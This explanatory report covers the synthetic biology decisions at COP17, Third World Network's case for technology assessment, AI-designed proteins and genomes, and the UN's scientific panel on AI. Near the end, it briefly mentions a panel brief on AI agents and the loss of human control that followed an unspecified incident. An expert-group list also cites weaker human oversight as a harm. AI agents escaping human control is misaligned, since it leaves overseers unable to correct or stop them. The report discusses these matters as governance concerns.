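COP17 opened in Yerevan, Armenia, on 19 October 2026. Governments adopted nearly 50 decisions there, including one on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity secretariat's press release, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The release does not describe that decision's terms, so it does not show whether the Parties created a new expert group, which topics or method they gave it, or whether they adopted the action plan. The Nairobi draft does not resolve these questions, because it contained both the proposal for a new group and the paragraph that would have ended the work.

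In Yerevan, governments also took a decision on the risk assessment of living modified organisms, which the Cartagena Protocol covers. They agreed on operating rules for a permanent body through which indigenous peoples and local communities can take part in the convention's work. That body could become a place to raise questions of consent and cultural value, which a risk assessor might leave out. The next COP is in Ecuador in 2028.

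### Cost, duplication and lost benefits

Panama told the Nairobi meeting that the expert group was neither a useful process nor a responsible use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations or tasks. They have a point about results, because eight years after decision 14/19 the first task on the draft list was still to develop a method. Two successive groups had named ten priorities between them without settling the case for or against any application.

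Governments are partly responsible for that. They ran the 2022 process once, declined to renew it, gave its successor a different brief, and argued in Nairobi about whether to have a successor at all. No group has yet had several cycles to apply one method, so nobody knows what it could achieve. If the Parties can provide those conditions, a narrow trial on one topic would answer Panama better than another broad survey. Otherwise, ending the work would at least save them money.

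The argument about duplication is that governments already carry out risk assessments under the Cartagena Protocol, so a CBD expert group would add little by studying the ecology of a living organism, such as the invented moth, again. Governments already know about this overlap, since the Protocol's governing body recommended a coordinated approach to synthetic biology in 2014.

TWN replies that the Protocol covers only living modified organisms and does not require assessment of whether they work or how they affect people's livelihoods. Engineered yeast, for example, can brew vanilla flavouring. The yeast is a living modified organism, but it stays in a steel tank, and the purified flavouring is not alive. A risk assessor could find nothing wrong even as vanilla farmers lose their market. Design software and non-living sprays also fall outside the Protocol.

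TWN overstates the gap a little. Article 26 of the Protocol allows governments to weigh socio-economic considerations when they decide on imports. But the article is optional and covers only considerations that arise from an organism's impact on biodiversity, so it probably wouldn't help the vanilla farmers. On balance, TWN's argument is more convincing, except on ecological risk from living organisms, where a second study needs a special reason.

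The Protocol's own rules are also disputed. Lim (2025), in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop*, reports that a small minority of Parties blocked progress on further risk assessment guidance at a meeting in Panama in October 2025. Lim writes for TWN, so this too is an advocate's account. If the account is right, governments cannot assume that the Protocol will keep up with new kinds of organism. Argentina and Australia, two of the five countries that wanted to stop the CBD's work, have never ratified the Protocol, so its risk assessment rules do not bind them.

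The argument about lost benefits is more urgent. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research argues that existing conservation methods often need a lot of money and labour, are hard to scale up, and cannot halt biodiversity loss on their own. It says countries therefore need the capacity to research, develop and benefit from synthetic biology "rather than additional assessments or dedicated horizon-scanning exercises". The official stocktake for Yerevan partly supports the network's case, since it found the world off track to meet the 23 targets by 2030. If a gene drive could rid an island of the rats that eat its seabirds' eggs, years of delay might lead to a species' extinction.

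The stocktake shows that present efforts are insufficient, but not that synthetic biology would do better. The secretariat attributes the slow progress partly to missing finance, harmful subsidies and poor access to technology and data. Capacity is also not a real alternative to assessment, because a national laboratory that can build a gene drive needs people who can predict where it will spread. Many of the same geneticists and ecologists could do both jobs. Target Malaria itself stresses the importance of case-by-case, science-based assessment, so the disagreement is about the additional, broader exercise.

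The bracketed topics in the Nairobi draft included applications for conservation, under which experts would have examined the benefits that the network expects. The network's members might reasonably object that only field research, not a panel reading published papers, can show whether a gene drive works on an island. TWN accepts research that carries no commitment to release, but even a field trial of a gene drive could itself become a release.

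## How has Third World Network applied the idea to artificial intelligence?

Third World Network (TWN) has pressed for assessment of AI mainly where companies use it to design genes and proteins, because the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) already deals with synthetic biology. On AI in general, TWN has reported the demands of others, including a coalition it has belonged to, but it does not appear to have asked for a UN assessment in its own name. The UN has set up a scientific panel that does part of the work of assessing AI, but the panel doesn't review AI systems before their release.

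### How a model proposes a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order largely determines how the chain folds and what it does. To build a generative model, developers train software to predict hidden parts of millions of known chains, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. After enough rounds, its predictions reflect which amino acids tend to occur together in natural proteins. A user can then request, for example, a new enzyme of a certain family, and the model assembles a chain from likely amino acids.

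At this point the user has only a string of letters. A laboratory still has to make DNA that encodes the chain, put it into a cell and test whether the protein does anything. Other models generate DNA sequences in a similar way. Promoters call the practice generative biology.

### The argument of Black Box Biotech

*Black Box Biotech* (Thomas 2024), published by the African Centre for Biodiversity in Johannesburg, is the campaign's main paper on artificial intelligence. Its author, Jim Thomas, used to work for ETC Group. A notice to readers from Third World Network (TWN), *‘Black Box’ Biotechnology* (2024), says the Centre produced the paper "together with" TWN and ETC Group, but the Centre's acknowledgments credit the two groups with reviewing the text and collaborating on the issues. TWN repeated the paper's main claims in its notice without distancing itself from them, so it is fair to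 treat them as broadly TWN's view.

Thomas's title refers to the models' opacity. Nobody can fully explain why a model chose one sequence over another, or which of its training sequences influenced the choice. A biosafety assessor normally wants to know which organism a gene came from and why the designer picked it. If a model had written the gene in the invented cabbage moth, there would be no donor organism, and the designer might only be able to say that the model ranked the sequence highly. Thomas concludes that independent safety analysis becomes difficult and that it may be unclear who is liable for damage.

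This is only partly convincing. An assessor can read the finished gene letter by letter and test the moths, regardless of how the software designed it. But if the gene is unlike anything in nature, the assessor has no record of how similar genes behave to compare it with. That problem gets worse as designs move further from known sequences.

Thomas also argues that generative models produce plausible output that may be wrong, so a designed organism could contain an error equivalent to a chatbot's invented reference. Most of his evidence concerns chatbots and image generators, including a 2023 estimate that chatbots hallucinated 27% of the time. Laboratory testing should catch many designs that fail, but it is less likely to show what a working protein does in a field over several seasons.

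On biosafety and biosecurity, Thomas warns that faster design could overwhelm regulators with applications and that malicious users could use the same tools to make toxins or pathogens. Both warnings assume that the tools work, which is in some tension with the paper's charge of hype elsewhere, although Thomas does add "if effective".

The paper's case on benefit-sharing is stronger. Under the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the CBD, those who profit from a plant or microbe should share the benefits with the country or community that provided it. AI companies train their models on genetic sequences from public databases, which they can use for free. If a design draws on thousands of sequences, nobody can easily say whom to pay. Thomas therefore wants companies to pay into a common fund for training on the data, without anyone having to trace a particular product to its sources. Governments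 agreed on such a fund in Cali two months later, and its list of sectors that should contribute includes AI services, but contributions are voluntary. Thomas also mentions Basecamp Research, a British start-up that describes its model as "Nagoya-ready", so some tracing may be possible if developers record where their data came from.

The last main complaint is about concentration. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker NVIDIA and China's Alibaba have all moved into the field, and Thomas considers them inexperienced in biological risk and skilled at avoiding regulation. Thomas notes that Meta closed its protein project in 2023, so companies that enter the field may not stay or succeed.

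### Was it hype?

Thomas calls generative AI "more hype than substance" and the promises of generative biology speculative. Laboratory results have made the criticism of generative biology outdated. One model in the paper, Salesforce's ProGen, was trained on 280 million proteins and then on 56,000 lysozymes, a class of enzymes. Its developers had already reported in 2023 that some of its artificial lysozymes worked about as well as natural ones.

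The evidence from 2025 is even stronger. Thomas had reported only a claim by Profluent, an American company, that its gene-editing proteins would work. In July 2025 Profluent's researchers reported in *Nature* that one of them edited human cells about as effectively as the standard natural protein, despite differing from it by some 400 mutations. In September 2025 Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues, at the Arc Institute and Stanford University, reported using AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses.

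Most of those designs failed, and the virus genomes are tiny compared with a moth's, but a model that can write even a small working genome is doing more than producing credible-looking text. The paper's scepticism about environmental promises is better justified, since neither result shows that an AI-designed organism can restore a habitat or cut pesticide use on a farm. If anything, the technical success makes the request for assessment more reasonable, because a tool that produces functioning organisms can also produce harmful ones.

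The paper applies a looser standard of evidence to claims that support its own side than TWN sets for claims of benefits. As evidence of protein scientists' doubts about AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, Thomas cites a journal article but also a Reddit thread, which would not meet TWN's standard.

### What the biodiversity convention's experts concluded

Thomas asks the CBD's member governments to:

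- start making policy on the combination of AI and synthetic biology
- have an expert group assess it further, including its effects on livelihoods, culture and traditional knowledge
- have the secretariat publish technical studies on AI and take part in the UN's wider work on it
- consider rules for data sets, models and automated laboratories
- make companies that train models on genetic data pay into the common fund.

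The first four largely repeat the recommendations of the CBD's 2023–24 expert group, which Thomas quotes, so the overlap does not independently confirm either the paper or the group's findings.

In its report to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), that group was more measured than Thomas about what the technology can do. The experts expected start-ups to bring new engineered proteins to market within three to five years, but thought plant breeding would progress more slowly. They said that turning a model's output into a working product was still difficult and needed human expertise. They thought the technology could help conservation, for example through proteins that break down plastic, but could also do harm, for example if new proteins persisted in the environment. They shared Thomas's concerns about hallucination, opaque design and the tracing of genetic data. They also pointed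 out a legal gap, because the CBD's supplementary agreement on liability covers living modified organisms but not products such as synthetic proteins.

The smaller group chose five priorities in May 2026, but the experts had time to consider only AI. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026) lists four potential positive impacts, including faster development of conservation tools and better predictions for risk assessment. It also lists ten potential negative impacts, including weaker human oversight, computers' heavy use of resources, and the concentration of data in a few hands.

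The count of ten against four is weak evidence about the balance of harm and benefit, because the experts called their work preliminary and did not estimate how likely or serious any item was. One item, that AI could make engineered organisms fitter, appears on both lists. Greater fitness might be useful in a closed tank and dangerous outside it. An assessor would need to consider a particular organism in a particular place to decide which matters more, and the group could not have been that specific in a four-day meeting under a general heading.

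### TWN and AI in general

TWN's writing on AI outside biology is mostly news. In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, Lean (2026) reported for TWN on a joint statement that two networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued in July 2026 before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation that belongs to the Alliance, published the full text.

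The networks say that communities in poorer countries supply labour, minerals, energy and water for AI but have little power over it. They want AI developers to follow the precautionary principle and governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", an idea from environmental law that all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. In practice, rich countries would help pay for locally led AI in the South. Researchers there would get access to publicly owned computing power through a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

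The statement's most forceful demand is a worldwide moratorium on selling or using AI that seriously endangers human rights, such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. This demand differs from technology assessment because the networks have already judged these uses and want governments to stop them. The statement does not propose a body to examine AI systems whose effects are still unclear.

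The Global Digital Justice Forum's own submission to the Dialogue, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), comes much closer to TWN's idea. It asks for an independent mechanism to carry out mandatory risk assessments of high-risk AI before deployment and audits afterwards, and criticises debates on AI safety for lacking "binding global baselines for technology assessment". The CSO for FfD's *Technology*, a page by the civil society coalition on development finance, goes further and asks for a UN technology assessment mechanism that would examine how digital technologies affect work, livelihoods and the environment. It also calls for public participation and for considering options that don't involve technology.

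The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, from April 2023, lists both TWN and ETC Group as members. TWN also helped organise a strategy meeting with the Forum in Penang in March 2024, according to IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum*, a page by the Forum's secretariat. TWN's article doesn't mention this connection. By 2026 the Forum had 45 member organisations and the Alliance 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. It is unclear whether TWN belongs to the Alliance. The joint statement carries only the names of the two networks, so it does not show whether TWN endorsed it separately.

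The Forum's demands should therefore not be read as TWN's own words, although TWN was a member in 2023 and probably has some sympathy with them. The same caution applies to TWN's news from the UN. Raja (2026), in *UN*, reported for TWN that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had called for agreed red lines on AI and independent verification because advanced systems could pose an existential risk. The article adds no demand from TWN. The Forum had complained in 2023 that an "unhelpful long-termism" guided the mapping of AI risks and drew attention away from present harms, so the campaigners may not share Türk's priorities.

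### What the UN has now

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, instead of giving the work to the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. The panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026). It released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) on 1 July. According to a United Nations press release (2026), safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

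The panel has several features that TWN wants in an assessor. Its subjects go well beyond technical failure and include economic effects, the environment, human rights, culture and child safety (UN News, 2026). Its members come from the South as well as the North. According to a United Nations transcript, the co-chairs who presented the report were Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments, but this alone does not rule out the commercial interests that worry TWN.

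Public participation is weaker in the UN's work on AI than under the CBD. The CBD's 2026 expert group included one expert each from indigenous peoples and local communities, women's organisations and youth organisations. The AI panel's places go to individual experts, and the UN leaves wider discussion to the Global Dialogue, where governments meet companies, academics and civil society. The first Dialogue lasted two days. The Forum had asked the UN to give participants outside government at least half of the rotating speaking time, provide money for travel, and let a civil society representative help with the summary. Afterwards the Forum joined four other coalitions in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which recommends ways to strengthen future dialogues.

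The panel can examine particular cases. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe, lists a September 2026 brief by the panel on AI agents and the loss of human control. The panel wrote it after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whereas TWN wants assessment before deployment. Nobody at the UN is responsible for examining new models before their release, and the panel cannot delay a release.

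The CBD's expert groups and ETC Group's proposed treaty body were also advisory, so the lack of a power to delay is less serious than it seems. The larger difference is that ETC Group wanted the advice to be given before the technology was introduced.

### The case for a panel that only reports

At the launch, critics asked why the panel had not called for an international body to review advanced models before release. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz (2026), the panel answered that its task was to present evidence, and that policy recommendations could compromise the report's scientific neutrality and prevent countries from accepting it. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes the panel's mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political".

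The CBD's experience supports this answer. Its expert groups mixed evidence with recommendations to governments, and a few governments tried to end the process. Opponents of the AI panel have less to object to. The panel's forty members also could not study every new model, and a general report can remain useful after a particular model is obsolete.

The disadvantage is that a government can praise the report and do nothing. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments at the launch "do not wait", but the panel's evidence does not oblige them to act. The panel's argument explains why it should not do the reviewing itself, but a separate review body could use its findings without compromising the panel's neutrality.

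### Access or scrutiny

Many people concerned with development worry more that poorer countries will miss out on AI. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the South, where most countries lack the means to build, govern and benefit from it. UN India reports that Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund so that countries are not "logged out" of the AI age. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a global hub to build skills and transfer AI technology.

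On this view, prior assessment could make things worse. A district hospital without a radiologist may gain more from an imperfect tool for reading scans than from another year of study. A small developer in Nairobi may not be able to afford a lengthy review that a large American company can, so a strict rule could entrench the concentration that the campaigners dislike. A country also has little leverage if a supplier refuses a review, since the supplier can stay away. Lean cites an estimate that American language models received about 93% of global visits to the main platforms in August 2025, which suggests that some countries have few suppliers to turn to.

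But the hospital still needs to know whether the tool works on its own patients, whose scans may differ from those the developer used. A welfare office that buys software to detect fraud could wrongly cut off benefits to thousands of families, and wider access to that software would spread the mistake. The South Centre itself puts governing AI alongside building it, and warns that countries could come to depend on foreign systems trained on their own data. The case for access is strongest for tools that a hospital or school can test locally and stop using, and much weaker for systems such as spyware, where the people harmed usually did not choose the technology.
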